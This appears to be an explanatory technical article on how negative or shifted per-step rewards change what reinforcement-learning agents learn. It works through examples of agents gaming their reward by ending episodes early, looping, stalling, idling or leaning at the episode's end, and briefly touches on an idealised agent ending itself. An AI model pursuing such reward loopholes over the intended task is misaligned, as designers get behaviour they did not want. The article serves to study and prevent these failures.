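# How reward shaping changes learned behaviour when per-step rewards are zero or negative

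## Rewards, returns and the two effects of changing a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the highest total of numerical rewards. A human designer writes the rule that produces the rewards, and in many tasks every reward is zero or negative. For example, an agent in a maze might receive -1 for every step until the episode ends. The designer wants it to find the exit quickly, but falling into a pit in the maze also ends the episode. If the pit is three steps from the start and the exit is twenty, a well-trained agent will jump into the pit, because a total of -3 is higher than a total of -20.

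The agent learned correctly, because jumping had the highest total under the reward as written. If we fill in the pit and make the maze much larger, an agent may still fail to leave, this time because random wandering almost never reaches the exit and training stops before the agent has learned a route. Designers try to fix both kinds of failure by adding a bonus for progress, shrinking a penalty, or raising every reward by one. People often call all these adjustments "reward shaping". An adjustment that fixes one failure can easily cause the other, so it helps to be exact about what a reward is and how an agent learns from it.

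### States, returns and endings

At each step the agent observes a state (in the maze, the cell it stands in), takes an action (a move to a neighbouring cell) and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. The policy may specify one action for each state or assign probabilities to the available actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending. The standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

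The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of rewards over the episode. For an episode of T steps the return from the start is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T-1) r_T

where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 1 every reward counts in full, and the return in the maze is simply minus the number of steps. With γ below 1, later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, "expected" because the moves or the maze may involve chance.

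Murphy (2024), in the book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the return finite when the interaction could go on forever, and it favours reaching a goal sooner: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting also limits the total penalty an agent can receive for a long episode. A reward of -1 per step adds up to -(1 - γⁿ)/(1 - γ) over n steps, which for γ = 0.99 can never fall below -100. An episode of 500 steps then returns about -99.3 and one of 1,000 steps about -100, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid the longer one.

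The action value, or Q-value, is the return the agent expects after taking a given action in a given state and following its policy from then on. The advantage is the action value minus the value of the state, which is the average action value under that policy. An advantage can be positive even when every reward is zero or negative. For example, suppose the agent is at a fork where going left has an action value of -8 and going right has one of -12, and it picks each half the time. The state's value is -10, so going left has an advantage of +2 and going right has an advantage of -2.

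An episode can end by termination or truncation. Termination is part of the task, such as reaching the exit or falling into the pit. By convention no reward follows it, so a terminal state has a value of zero. When all rewards are zero or negative, that is also the highest value any state can have. Truncation happens when a time limit stops the episode before the task is over, when more negative rewards would have followed. If the learning program treats a time-out as a termination, it assigns a value of zero to a state that may be deep inside the maze.

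In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) work with robot arms and other robots. When their agent runs out of time, they move it to a new starting position but continue the same episode, and they add a penalty for the time the reset takes. With a reward of -1 per step, a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an agent that times out three times and then reaches the goal in 25 steps has a return of -385. The agent therefore can't escape the penalties by waiting for the time limit. They conclude that the time limit is a setting the learning system may tune, not part of the problem itself.

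### Why designers charge instead of paying

Designers most often use negative per-step rewards because they want the task finished quickly. The textbook case is finding the shortest path through a network, where every move gives a reward of -1 and the shortest path therefore has the highest return. Vasan and colleagues call a task with -1 per step and termination only at the goal a minimum-time task, and they recommend it for jobs such as picking up an object or driving to a destination. The designer has to specify how to recognise success, but not how the robot should move. The designer also doesn't have to choose a discount factor to make speed matter. A single reward of +1 at the goal does require one, because without discounting every policy that eventually reaches the goal gets the same return, however long it takes.

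The maze with the pit violates one condition of this recipe because an episode can end in a second way. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) describes the aim under a uniform negative reward as minimising the number of steps before reaching a terminal state. Which terminal state the agent reaches doesn't matter unless the rewards for entering them differ.

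Other negative rewards represent resource use or harm. Control engineers formulate their problems in terms of costs, and a robot's designer may penalise energy use or jerky movement. When the task is to prevent something, the natural reward is zero while all goes well and negative when something goes wrong. For example, a balancing robot receives -1 when its pole falls, and a program that defends a computer network loses points when an intruder takes over a machine. A perfect episode in such a task has a return of zero. Designers can often list the failures more easily than they can assign a positive value to each uneventful second.

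### How a reward changes behaviour

An agent observes one reward at a time, never the expected return of a policy, and must learn from those rewards. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides methods that don't use a model of the environment into two families. Value-based methods estimate how good states or actions are and derive the policy from those estimates, while policy optimisation methods adjust the policy's parameters directly.

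Q-learning is the standard value-based method. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action, and after each step, in which action a in state s yields reward r and leads to state s', it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a' available in the new state, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The first two terms in the bracket form a target, which is the reward just received plus the best value currently estimated for the next state. Each update moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards that target. Suppose all estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. The agent's first step in the maze has a target of -1, so the estimate for that move drops to -0.5. After many visits, the estimate for the move into the exit settles at -1, the estimate for the best move one cell earlier settles at -2, and so on back to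 the start. During learning, the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one, so that it keeps trying alternatives.

The effect of a reward early in training depends on the initial value estimates. Müller and Kudenko show that when every estimate starts at the same value Q₀, the first update raises the estimate if the reward exceeds (1 - γ)Q₀ and lowers it if the reward is smaller. With γ = 0.99, a reward of -1 therefore lowers an estimate that began at 0 and raises one that began at -200. The same penalty can thus make an agent avoid the action it has just tried or repeat it. In small problems where a table holds every estimate, this dependence disappears in the long run. Q-learning converges to the true values of the best policy from any starting point if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable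 rate. This guarantee does not hold when a neural network replaces the table.

Policy-gradient methods, the main form of policy optimisation, don't use the table. They adjust the parameters that determine the policy's probability of choosing each action. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the agent plays an episode, computes the return that followed each action, and shifts the parameters to make that action more probable, by an amount proportional to the return. If the return is negative, the shift makes the action less probable. In a task with only negative rewards, REINFORCE therefore pushes down the probability of every action it samples. It still learns, because it pushes down harder on actions with more negative returns and the probabilities must add up to 1.

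At the fork in the maze, for example, the policy has a numerical preference for each branch, and a softmax turns these preferences into probabilities, currently one half each. If the agent goes left and gets -8, the preference for left changes by -4, before scaling by the step size. If it goes right and gets -12, the preference for left changes by +6. The average change is +1, so the agent learns to go left over many episodes, but each episode in which it goes left lowers its preference for left. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline from the return before the update, usually an estimate of the state's value. With a baseline of -10, the two returns become +2 and -2, and both episodes change the preference for left by +1. This removes the noise without changing the average update. Murphy proves that any baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged,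 because the baseline multiplies the gradient of a sum of probabilities, which is zero since the sum is always 1.

### Which policy is best, and which policy the agent finds

Adding a constant to the reward can matter, even though it looks like subtracting a baseline. The learning rule subtracts a baseline after the rewards have been summed into the return, whereas changing the reward changes what goes into the sum. There are three common ways to change the reward.

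A constant shift adds the same number c to the reward at every step. Without discounting, this changes the return of a T-step episode by cT. If all episodes have the same length, every policy's return changes equally and their ranking stays the same. The ranking also stays the same in a task that never ends, with γ below 1, because every return changes by c/(1 - γ). In the maze, however, the policy determines how long the episode lasts, so a constant shift can change the ranking. Adding 2 to every reward there changes the step reward from -1 to +1, and the agent then does best by never leaving.

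Rescaling covers multiplying, clipping and normalising. If the designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number, all returns change in proportion and the best policy stays the same, though a policy-gradient method's updates also change in size and may become too small or too large. Clipping sets values beyond a limit to that limit, which can change which policy is best. If the lower limit is -1, a disaster that used to give a reward of -100 now gives -1, the same as an ordinary step.

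The third change is to add a shaping reward, an extra positive or negative reward that depends on what the agent does and is meant to guide it. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. One family of shaping rewards, potential-based shaping, has been proven not to change which policy is best.

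Any of these changes can have two effects. The change can alter which policy is best, which depends only on the task and the reward. In principle, one could check this without any learning by computing the expected return of every policy and comparing them. Or the change can leave the best policy the same but alter which policy the agent finds in the training it gets. This second effect also depends on the learning method, the starting estimates, the amount of exploration and the number of steps. A proof that the best policy is unchanged therefore doesn't show how fast the agent will learn, and Müller and Kudenko stress that learning can be faster or slower depending on the potential the designer chooses.

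In the maze without a pit, one possible reward gives -1 per step with no discounting, and another gives +1 at the exit and 0 before that, with γ = 0.99. If every move succeeds, both make the shortest route best, but a Q-learning agent whose estimates start at 0 learns very differently at first. Under the first reward, the estimated value of each move it tries drops below those of the moves it has not tried. Under the second, its estimates stay at 0 until it first reaches the exit, because every update target before then is 0.

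The second effect can do more than delay learning. Even where policy-gradient methods are guaranteed to converge, they may settle on a policy that no small adjustment improves but that is still far from the best. Training also has to stop at some point, so a reward that is correct in theory can still produce a useless agent for as long as the computing budget lasts.

The two cases can look alike, since an observer sees only an agent that does not leave by the exit. The designer can often tell them apart by comparing the return of the wanted behaviour, under the reward as written, with the return of what the agent actually does. In the maze with the pit, the wanted route has a return of -20 and the jump has a return of -3, so more training will only make the jumping more reliable, and the designer has to change the reward or the rules for ending an episode. If the wanted route has a higher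 return than the learned behaviour, the agent has not found it. Longer training or better exploration may then be enough, and changing the reward is safe only if the wanted route still has the highest return.

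## When a step penalty changes which policy is best

The agent in the maze jumps into the pit because the step penalty is large as well as negative. With a small enough penalty, walking to the exit would earn more total reward than jumping. In simple tasks, a designer can calculate the exact penalty at which the best policy changes.

### What a constant adds to the return

Suppose the designer adds the same number c to the reward at every step. An episode of T steps gains c on the first step, γc on the second, and so on up to γ^(T-1)c on the last. These amounts sum to

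c(1 - γ^T)/(1 - γ)

or simply cT without discounting. The only thing about the policy that enters this expression is T, so the ranking stays the same when all episodes have one fixed length, and also when they never end, because γ^T then shrinks to zero. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, treat the never-ending case and show that multiplying all rewards by a positive k and adding b turns each best-policy action value Q into kQ + b/(1 - γ), so the action with the highest value is still the same one.

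In the maze, by contrast, the 20-step walk to the exit gains 17c more than the 3-step route into the pit, because no reward follows an ending. Svoboda (2022), in *Sequential decisions under uncertainty*, represents an ending as a state that the agent can never leave and that gives zero reward forever. A constant shift adds c to the reward of every step before the ending, but not to those zeros. If the designer added c to the zeros too, every policy would gain the same amount. Müller and Kudenko, who point out that Sun and colleagues leave this out, treat the shift as a potential, which must be zero in terminal states. They conclude that shifting all rewards by the same amount can change the best policy when episodes end.

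### A goal ten steps away and a pit two steps away

Suppose the agent starts 10 steps from a goal and 2 steps from a pit, and the episode ends at either. Each step costs c, which amounts to a shift of -c in a task with no step reward. Entering the pit costs a further 5. Without discounting, the returns are

goal: -10c

pit: -2c - 5

Walking to the goal takes eight more steps than walking to the pit, so the pit is better when 8c > 5, or equivalently when c > 0.625. The agent can also wander forever without entering either. The table compares all three choices for four step rewards.

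| Reward per step | Goal | Pit | Never finishing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 (c = 1) | -10 | -7 | falls without limit | pit |
| -0.1 (c = 0.1) | -1 | -5.2 | falls without limit | goal |
| 0 (c = 0) | 0 | -5 | 0 | goal or never finishing |
| +0.1 | +1 | -4.8 | grows without limit | never finishing |

Only the second row produces the behaviour the designer wanted. With no step cost, the agent has a reason to avoid the pit but no reason to go to the goal, and with a positive step reward, it should avoid both.

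Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change which policy is best. For c = 0.1, the returns become -10 for the goal and -52 for the pit, so the goal is still better. If the designer multiplies only the step cost by 10, perhaps because the agent seems slow, the returns become -10 and -7, and the pit is better. The best policy depends on the ratio between the two penalties, and the goal is better only when the step cost is below one eighth of the pit's penalty. A designer who wants c = 1 can keep the goal better by raising the pit's penalty above 8.

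Discounting raises the threshold from 0.625. With γ = 0.9, the step penalties add up to 6.51c on the ten-step path to the goal and 1.9c on the two-step path to the pit. The pit's penalty of 5 arrives with the second step, so it is discounted to 4.5. The pit is now better when the difference in step penalties, 4.61c, is more than 4.5, which happens when c exceeds about 0.98. The threshold is higher because the eight extra steps to the goal come later than the pit's penalty would, so they are discounted more.

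### The same effect in a grid with unreliable moves

The third edition of Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, has a larger example in its chapter *Making Complex Decisions*. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid four squares wide and three high, with one blocked square. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square below it is an exit worth -1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. There is no discounting. Every square other than the exits gives the same reward, and the textbook varies this reward.

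When this step reward is between -0.0221 and 0, the best policy takes no risk of entering the -1 exit. In the corner below that exit, for example, the agent pushes into the bottom wall until it slips left, which takes ten tries on average. Moving left directly would take about one try, but with a one in nine chance of slipping upward into the -1 exit. Near the threshold, the two options have about the same expected loss. Pushing into the wall takes roughly nine extra steps at 0.022 each, or about 0.2 in total, and a one in nine chance of losing about 1.8 also averages 0.2.

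At a step reward of -0.04, the textbook's main setting, the agent still takes the long way round to the +1 exit, but it no longer waits for a lucky slip. Between -0.4278 and -0.0850, it takes the shortest route and accepts the risk of falling into the -1 exit. Below -1.6284, it heads for the nearest exit, even if that is the -1 exit. From the start, the -1 exit is four moves away and the +1 exit is five. If moves never slipped, the -1 exit would be better once the penalty for the extra step exceeded 2, the difference between the exit rewards. With any positive step reward, the agent avoids both exits and collects rewards forever. According to the chapter, six other policies are best in the remaining ranges.

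The changes come in this order because the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with the step reward, a result that *Making Complex Decisions* includes as an exercise. Without discounting, the slope of the line is the expected number of steps, so a larger penalty lowers the value of a policy with long episodes more than that of one with short episodes. As the penalty grows, the best policy can therefore only switch to one with a shorter expected episode. In the goal-and-pit example, the lines for the two policies have slopes of 10 and 2 and cross at a step reward of -0.625.

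A penalty applied once per episode doesn't change which policy is best. In *MDP*, Hahsler programs the same grid but attaches rewards to moves instead of squares, so the move into an exit earns the exit's reward and no step penalty. The best return from the start is then 0.745, compared with 0.705 in the third edition. Every other square's value is also higher by 0.04, which is one step penalty. Each finished episode avoids exactly one penalty, however long it lasted, so the best policy is the same under both conventions.

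### Why discounting weakens the pull of a distant goal

With a penalty of c per step, discounting limits the total penalty for wandering forever to c/(1 - γ). *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) explains that γ = 0.9 can represent a 10% chance at every step that there will be no next step. An agent facing that chance expects to take ten steps if it never finishes the task, so its average total penalty for wandering is 10c, which equals c/(1 - 0.9).

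Because of this limit, reaching a distant goal hardly improves the return. Reaching a goal N steps away is better than never finishing by cγ^N/(1 - γ). With γ = 0.9, this advantage is 3.49c for a goal 10 steps away, 0.05c for 50 steps and 0.0003c for 100 steps. Reaching the goal is still best in each case, but when the goal is distant, standing still can become better if moving is penalised even slightly more, for example because the designer also penalises energy use. For the goal 10 steps away, moving is worthwhile as long as the extra penalty is less than about 54% of the step penalty. For the goal 50 steps away, an extra penalty of just over 0.5% makes standing still the best policy. Without discounting, no extra penalty could do that, because the total penalty for standing still would grow without limit.

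The same limit can keep the agent out of the pit. With c = 0.1 and no discounting, the pit becomes the best choice once the goal is more than 52 steps away. With γ = 0.9, it never does, because wandering forever gives a return of −1, while the pit gives −4.69. However, discounting also leaves a distant goal with almost no advantage over wandering.

Discounting can also make an early reward outweigh a long run of later penalties that add up to more. In an exercise from *Making Complex Decisions*, an agent chooses between two corridors. The first gives a reward of +50 immediately and then -1 per step for 100 steps, and the second gives -50 and then +1 per step for 100 steps. The undiscounted totals are -50 and +50, so the second corridor is better without discounting. The first is better when the discount factor is below about 0.984.

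### When a step penalty does mean "as fast as possible"

In an undiscounted task, a step penalty specifies "reach the goal as fast as possible" if at least one policy is certain to reach the goal eventually and every policy that never reaches it has an unbounded total penalty. This is the shortest-path condition. *Making Complex Decisions* calls a policy "proper" if it is guaranteed to reach a terminal state. If the goal is the only terminal state and every step has the same penalty c, a proper policy has a return of -c times its expected number of steps, and any other policy has a return of minus infinity. The policy with the fewest expected steps therefore has the highest return.

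The textbook chapter *Dynamic Programming* has a four-by-four grid that satisfies the condition. Every move gives a reward of -1 until the episode ends, there is no discounting, and a move off the edge leaves the agent in the same square. An agent that pushes against the edge forever loses 1 each time, so it can't avoid the penalty by never finishing.

The pit breaks the condition by adding an ending with a finite penalty, and discounting breaks it by limiting the total penalty for wandering. A time limit can also break it if no penalties follow the cut-off. Hahsler ran 1,000 episodes of a randomly drawn policy that never found an exit, and each scored -4 because the program stopped after 100 moves, with a penalty of 0.04 per move. Without the cut-off, the total penalty would have grown without limit. An agent whose only alternative is an ending with a penalty of 5 does better to wait for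 the cut-off.

The penalties also have to be equal across states if the designer wants the best policy to be the fastest. Another exercise in *Making Complex Decisions* has two ordinary states, one with a penalty of 1 per step and the other with a penalty of 2. From either state, the agent can try to leave, which succeeds with probability 0.1, or try to switch to the other state, which succeeds with probability 0.8. If an agent in the higher-penalty state tries to leave at once, on average it needs 10 steps and receives a total penalty of 20. If it switches first, on average it needs 11.25 steps but receives a total penalty of only 12.5. Switching first is therefore the best policy, although it's slower. The shortest-path condition still holds, because an agent that switches back and forth forever accumulates a penalty without limit.

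If waiting is free, the condition fails altogether. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, consider tasks such as moving a vehicle to a target without a collision. For minimum time they charge 1 per step, and for minimum fuel they charge for the size of the control input, so a vehicle that does nothing pays nothing. Their general reward includes a bonus for reaching the target and a penalty for violating a constraint, and either event ends the episode. They prove, for systems without random noise, that the best policy under this reward also solves the original problem if three conditions hold:

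- the violation penalty is larger than the target bonus;
- the weight on the running cost is less than the bonus divided by τ, the largest total cost that a policy respecting the constraints incurs on its way to the target;
- the reward contains no additional guidance towards the target.

The second condition keeps the return for reaching the target above zero, which is the highest return an idle vehicle can get. For example, if the bonus is 5 and the route's total penalty before weighting is at most 10, the weight must be below 0.5. However, the designer needs to know τ in advance, which is partly why Ni and colleagues call the setup impractical as it stands. They therefore solve simpler versions of the task first and use the resulting policies to estimate τ.

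### An idealised agent and its own termination

The zero reward that follows an ending matters even for an agent with unlimited computing power. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that no one could run. The probabilities its world model assigns to the next observation may add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent has died and no observation comes. They prove that an agent maximising its expected total reward behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero.

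The first case is an agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent won't take an action that leads to certain immediate death, provided some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the usual range of 0 to 1 into -1 to 0, which turns death from the worst outcome into the best. The designer can prevent this by modelling death as an explicit state and shifting its reward along with the others.

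The two theorems cover certain death in a known environment, and an agent that must learn its environment may behave differently. AIXI observes only the histories in which it survives, so each risk it survives counts as evidence that the environment is safe. Martin and colleagues prove that, along the sequence of actions AIXI takes, its estimate of the probability of dying falls towards zero even if the true danger is high. They tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would shut itself down once it became capable of doing so. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge.

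## Why penalised agents end episodes early, stall or do nothing

An agent that receives only penalties can often reduce them without doing its task. It can end the episode early, delay the penalties so that discounting shrinks them, or avoid any action that incurs a penalty. Any of these can be the best policy under the given reward, but an agent can also get stuck in one when the best policy is to do the task. Most of the evidence comes from imitation learning and from legged robots, where designers have several standard remedies.

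### Rewards that are always negative or always positive

Negative per-step rewards cause termination bias, a tendency to end the episode by any route, while positive ones cause survival bias, a tendency to prolong it. Both biases arise because the agent receives no reward after the episode ends. They affect any agent that controls when it stops, including a language model penalised for each reasoning step.

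Adversarial imitation learning shows both biases clearly because its reward formula fixes the sign of the reward, whatever the task. The agent learns to copy an expert from recordings and receives no reward from the task itself. A second network, the discriminator, takes a state and an action and outputs D, an estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert. Training pushes D towards 1 for the expert's pairs and towards 0 for the agent's. The agent receives more reward when D is higher for its own pairs.

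Two reward formulas are common, log D and -log(1 - D), where D is the discriminator's output. Both increase with D, so they rank individual steps in the same order, but they have opposite signs. D and 1 - D both lie between 0 and 1, where logarithms are negative, so log D is always negative and -log(1 - D) is always positive. At D = 0.9 the two rewards are -0.11 and +2.30, and at D = 0.5, where the discriminator can't tell agent from expert, they are -0.69 and +0.69.

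Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derive when a positive reward makes an agent avoid finishing. They assume an ideal discriminator that gives R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. The agent copies the expert until one step before the end. If it then takes the expert's last action, it gets R and the episode is over. If it takes some other action, it gets 0, but it can follow that with an expert action for R, then another wrong action, and so on forever. From the moment of choice, this loop is worth

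γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 - γ²)

Looping is at least as good as finishing when γ ≥ 1 - γ², or about γ ≥ 0.618. The discount factors used in practice are far above that. At γ = 0.99, the loop is worth about 50R.

Looping can still give an agent more reward after the discriminator has been trained on its loops. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) works through a task in which the expert makes two moves, one to a middle state and one to the goal. The agent goes to the middle state, back to the start, to the middle state again and then to the goal. The discriminator learns to give almost no reward for the backward move, but the move from the start to the middle state still earns 63% as much as the move to the goal. With γ = 0.99, the detour has a higher return than the direct route unless that share is below about 2%.

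Jena and colleagues tested the formulas on five small grid tasks from the MiniGrid collection, using 1,000 expert episodes of about ten steps each. In Empty the agent walks to a goal square, and in DoorKey it must first fetch a key and unlock a door. Both tasks end only at the goal. The other three can also end in failure:

- in GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts;
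- in RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode either way;
- in DistShift, the episode ends at the goal or in lava.

They also ran each formula with D fixed at 0.5, so every step gave the same reward and the expert's recordings had no influence. The table gives the share of successful episodes from three training runs, with 20 test episodes per run.

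| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, trained D | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Positive, D = 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative, trained D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Negative, D = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |

With positive rewards, the agents almost never finished before the time limit. With negative rewards and an uninformative discriminator, the agent solved Empty every time. It received a constant -0.69 per step and the episode had only one possible ending, so it could learn to reach that ending quickly without an expert. The same reward never produced a success in RedBlueDoors, because opening the blue door immediately ends the episode sooner than opening the red one first. In GoToDoor, an agent that heads for the nearest door finds the red one by chance about a quarter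 of the time.

The low score in DoorKey probably has another cause. The quickest way to end an episode there is the correct one, so the correct policy earns the most reward. The agent must have failed to find that policy reliably in the training it got.

Training the discriminator raised the negative reward's success rate to between 0.83 and 0.93 on the tasks with several endings. By these figures, the negative reward failed outright only when the discriminator was uninformative, although Jena and colleagues describe it as failing on such tasks. A trained discriminator can partly offset the bias by penalising the wrong ending heavily. If D is 0.01 for opening the wrong door, that step gives a reward of -4.6, about the same as six or seven steps at D = 0.5. An agent then does better to walk to the right door if it is only a few steps further.

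### A neutral reward or a learned reward for the ending

Jena and colleagues propose the reward log D - log(1 - D), which they call neutral. It is positive when D is above 0.5 and negative when D is below. With an ideal discriminator, it gives +R for an expert action and -R for any other. The loop before the goal is now worth -R/(1 + γ), compared with +R for finishing. An agent that ends the episode early with a wrong action gets -R and misses the positive rewards for following the expert. Copying the expert is therefore best whatever the discount factor. On the three tasks with several endings, the neutral reward reached 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97, better than the negative reward each time, but by only about two to seven episodes out of 60.

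Kostrikov and colleagues keep the formula but change what happens after an episode ends. Like Svoboda, they treat the ending as a permanent, or absorbing, state, but they have the discriminator learn that state's reward instead of fixing it at zero. The state gives a good reward if the expert's episodes also end, because it then resembles expert behaviour, and a poor one if the expert avoids ending.

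In one of their experiments, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper had to hop forward without falling. With the positive formula and D fixed at 0.5, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score without any expert data. A good score in such a task may therefore come more from the sign of the reward than from imitation. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach or push blocks quickly. The positive formula failed completely even with 600 demonstrations, while the version with a learned absorbing-state reward succeeded with demonstrations that people had recorded in virtual reality.

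Kostrikov and colleagues object that the neutral formula gives mostly negative rewards early in training. An untrained agent is easy to distinguish from an expert, so D is low, and the agent learns to end episodes before it learns to imitate. The argument from the ideal discriminator doesn't resolve this objection because it only establishes which policy is best, and the agent may not find that policy.

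*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021) reports results that fit the objection. On three simulated walking and hopping robots, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, the neutral formula had normalised scores of 0.014 or less, while the positive formula scored above 1. The negative formula did as badly as the neutral one. On HalfCheetah, all three scored about 1.1. Episodes there always run to the time limit, so the agent cannot gain by ending one early.

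Jena and colleagues object to the learned absorbing-state reward because it requires changes to the environment's code, which the designer may not control, and because agents trained with it learned more slowly in their tests. The reward also doesn't distinguish between endings. An agent that opens the wrong door enters the same absorbing state as an expert who opened the right one, and collects the same reward from then on. If most of the return comes from that state, the choice of door hardly matters. The method's success rates were 0.26 in GoToDoor, 0.70 in RedBlueDoors and 0.76 in DistShift. Jena and colleagues tested their own version of the method, which doesn't reuse stored experience as the original does, so their comparison of learning speed is weaker evidence than the argument about shared endings. The neutral formula seems better for tasks with several wrong endings, and the learned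 reward for tasks where the main difficulty is staying upright.

### A false optimum in a pendulum task

Termination bias also appears when a designer writes the costs by hand. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) studied a pendulum that a motor should balance upright. Each step costs the squared angle from upright plus the squared torque. The controller applies a torque of θ times the angle, and θ is its only parameter, so they could plot the average cost for every possible policy. The best value is about θ = -0.1, which pushes the pendulum back towards upright. A false optimum lies near θ = 0, where the motor does nothing and the pendulum hangs straight down.

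A common way to remove such a false optimum is to end the episode when the system strays too far. Hämäläinen and colleagues ended it when the angle passed 2 radians, about 115 degrees. This removed the optimum because the pendulum could no longer reach the hanging position. But it created another at θ = 0.5, where the motor pushes the pendulum in the direction it is already leaning and so ends the episode quickly. The policy at θ = -0.1 is still better, but an optimiser that starts near 0.5 will settle there.

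Adding a penalty to the last step, or a bonus to every step before it, made the optimisation landscape much smoother. So did replacing the costs with rewards of the form e^(-angle²) and e^(-torque²), which always lie between 0 and 1. With these exponential rewards, the designer doesn't have to tune a bonus or penalty. In a separate test on the pendulum, however, the optimiser made slower progress with them than with the squared costs. A squared cost penalises one very bad step heavily, whereas an exponential reward can fall by at most 1 on that step.

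Robotics programs often use termination as a punishment. In *DeepMimic* (2018), a simulated character that falls gets zero reward for the rest of the episode. In *CaT* (2024), a method for legged robots, violating a constraint cuts off future rewards with a probability that grows with the size of the violation. Both methods depend on the lost rewards being positive. If they were negative, falling or violating a constraint would raise the return.

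### Putting penalties off

Discounting gives an agent a reason to delay any penalty it can't avoid. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 that arrives 100 steps later weighs only 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37. Suppose an agent must take a penalty X at some point but can choose when, and each step of waiting costs c. Taking the penalty now costs X, and waiting one step first costs c + γX. Waiting is therefore better when

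c < (1 - γ)X

For X = 100 and γ = 0.99, waiting gives a higher return if the penalty for waiting is less than 1 per step. The comparison is the same at every later step, so the agent keeps waiting for as long as the task allows.

*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (Rudin, Hoeller et al., 2022) describes a four-legged robot that learned to stand still until the last moment and then run. The robot had six seconds to reach a target one to five metres away. It received a reward for being near the target only during the last second, but penalties for torque, abrupt movements and collisions applied throughout and were larger when it walked. Setting off late did not delay the reward, so the robot lost nothing by waiting as long as it arrived in time. Waiting also meant that the penalties for walking were discounted more. With 50 decisions per second and γ =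 0.99, for example, walking four seconds later would reduce their weight to 13%.

The designers used discounting because the learning algorithm needs γ below 1 for stability, not because they wanted the robot to value energy less when it used it later. They added a penalty of -1, before scaling, for every step on which the robot moved slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target. This raises c in the inequality above. However, a robot can avoid the penalty by creeping along at slightly more than 0.1 metres per second, and one that stops for a good reason still incurs it.

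The same robot could also exploit the end of the episode, because nothing that happened afterwards counted. Rudin and colleagues found that if the rewarded period at the end was too short, the robot jumped or leaned towards the target at the last moment. The simulated episode ended before the fall could affect its reward, but a real robot would have crashed. The rewarded period had to be long enough for the robot to stop and stand at the target.

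### Doing nothing

If an agent gets zero reward for doing nothing and no other reward is positive, no policy can achieve a higher return than the zero it gets by doing nothing. This is true of Ni and colleagues' idle vehicle unless the designer adds a bonus for reaching the target.

A bonus for reaching the goal helps only if it outweighs the total penalty for getting there. Suppose each step of movement gives a reward of −0.1, standing still gives 0, and reaching the goal gives 5. Without discounting, walking is worthwhile when the goal is fewer than 50 steps away. With γ = 0.99, standing still is better from 41 steps onwards, because the bonus comes at the end and is discounted more heavily than the penalties before it.

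Even when the goal is close enough to be worth reaching, the agent may not learn this. Its first random movements are penalised and rarely reach the goal, so the estimated value of moving falls below zero while that of standing still stays at zero. Rudin and colleagues therefore gave their robot a temporary reward for moving towards the target, and removed it once the robot was earning half of the maximum task reward. Because the extra reward was removed before training ended, it could not affect which policy was best under the final reward.

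In the pendulum study, a pendulum that hangs down is penalised for its angle, but its motor uses no torque. As Hämäläinen and colleagues increase the weight on torque, the total penalties for hanging down and for the true optimum become closer, and a search over many values of θ becomes more likely to settle on hanging down. They compare this with a simulated human figure that lies on the ground because its designer has penalised effort too heavily.

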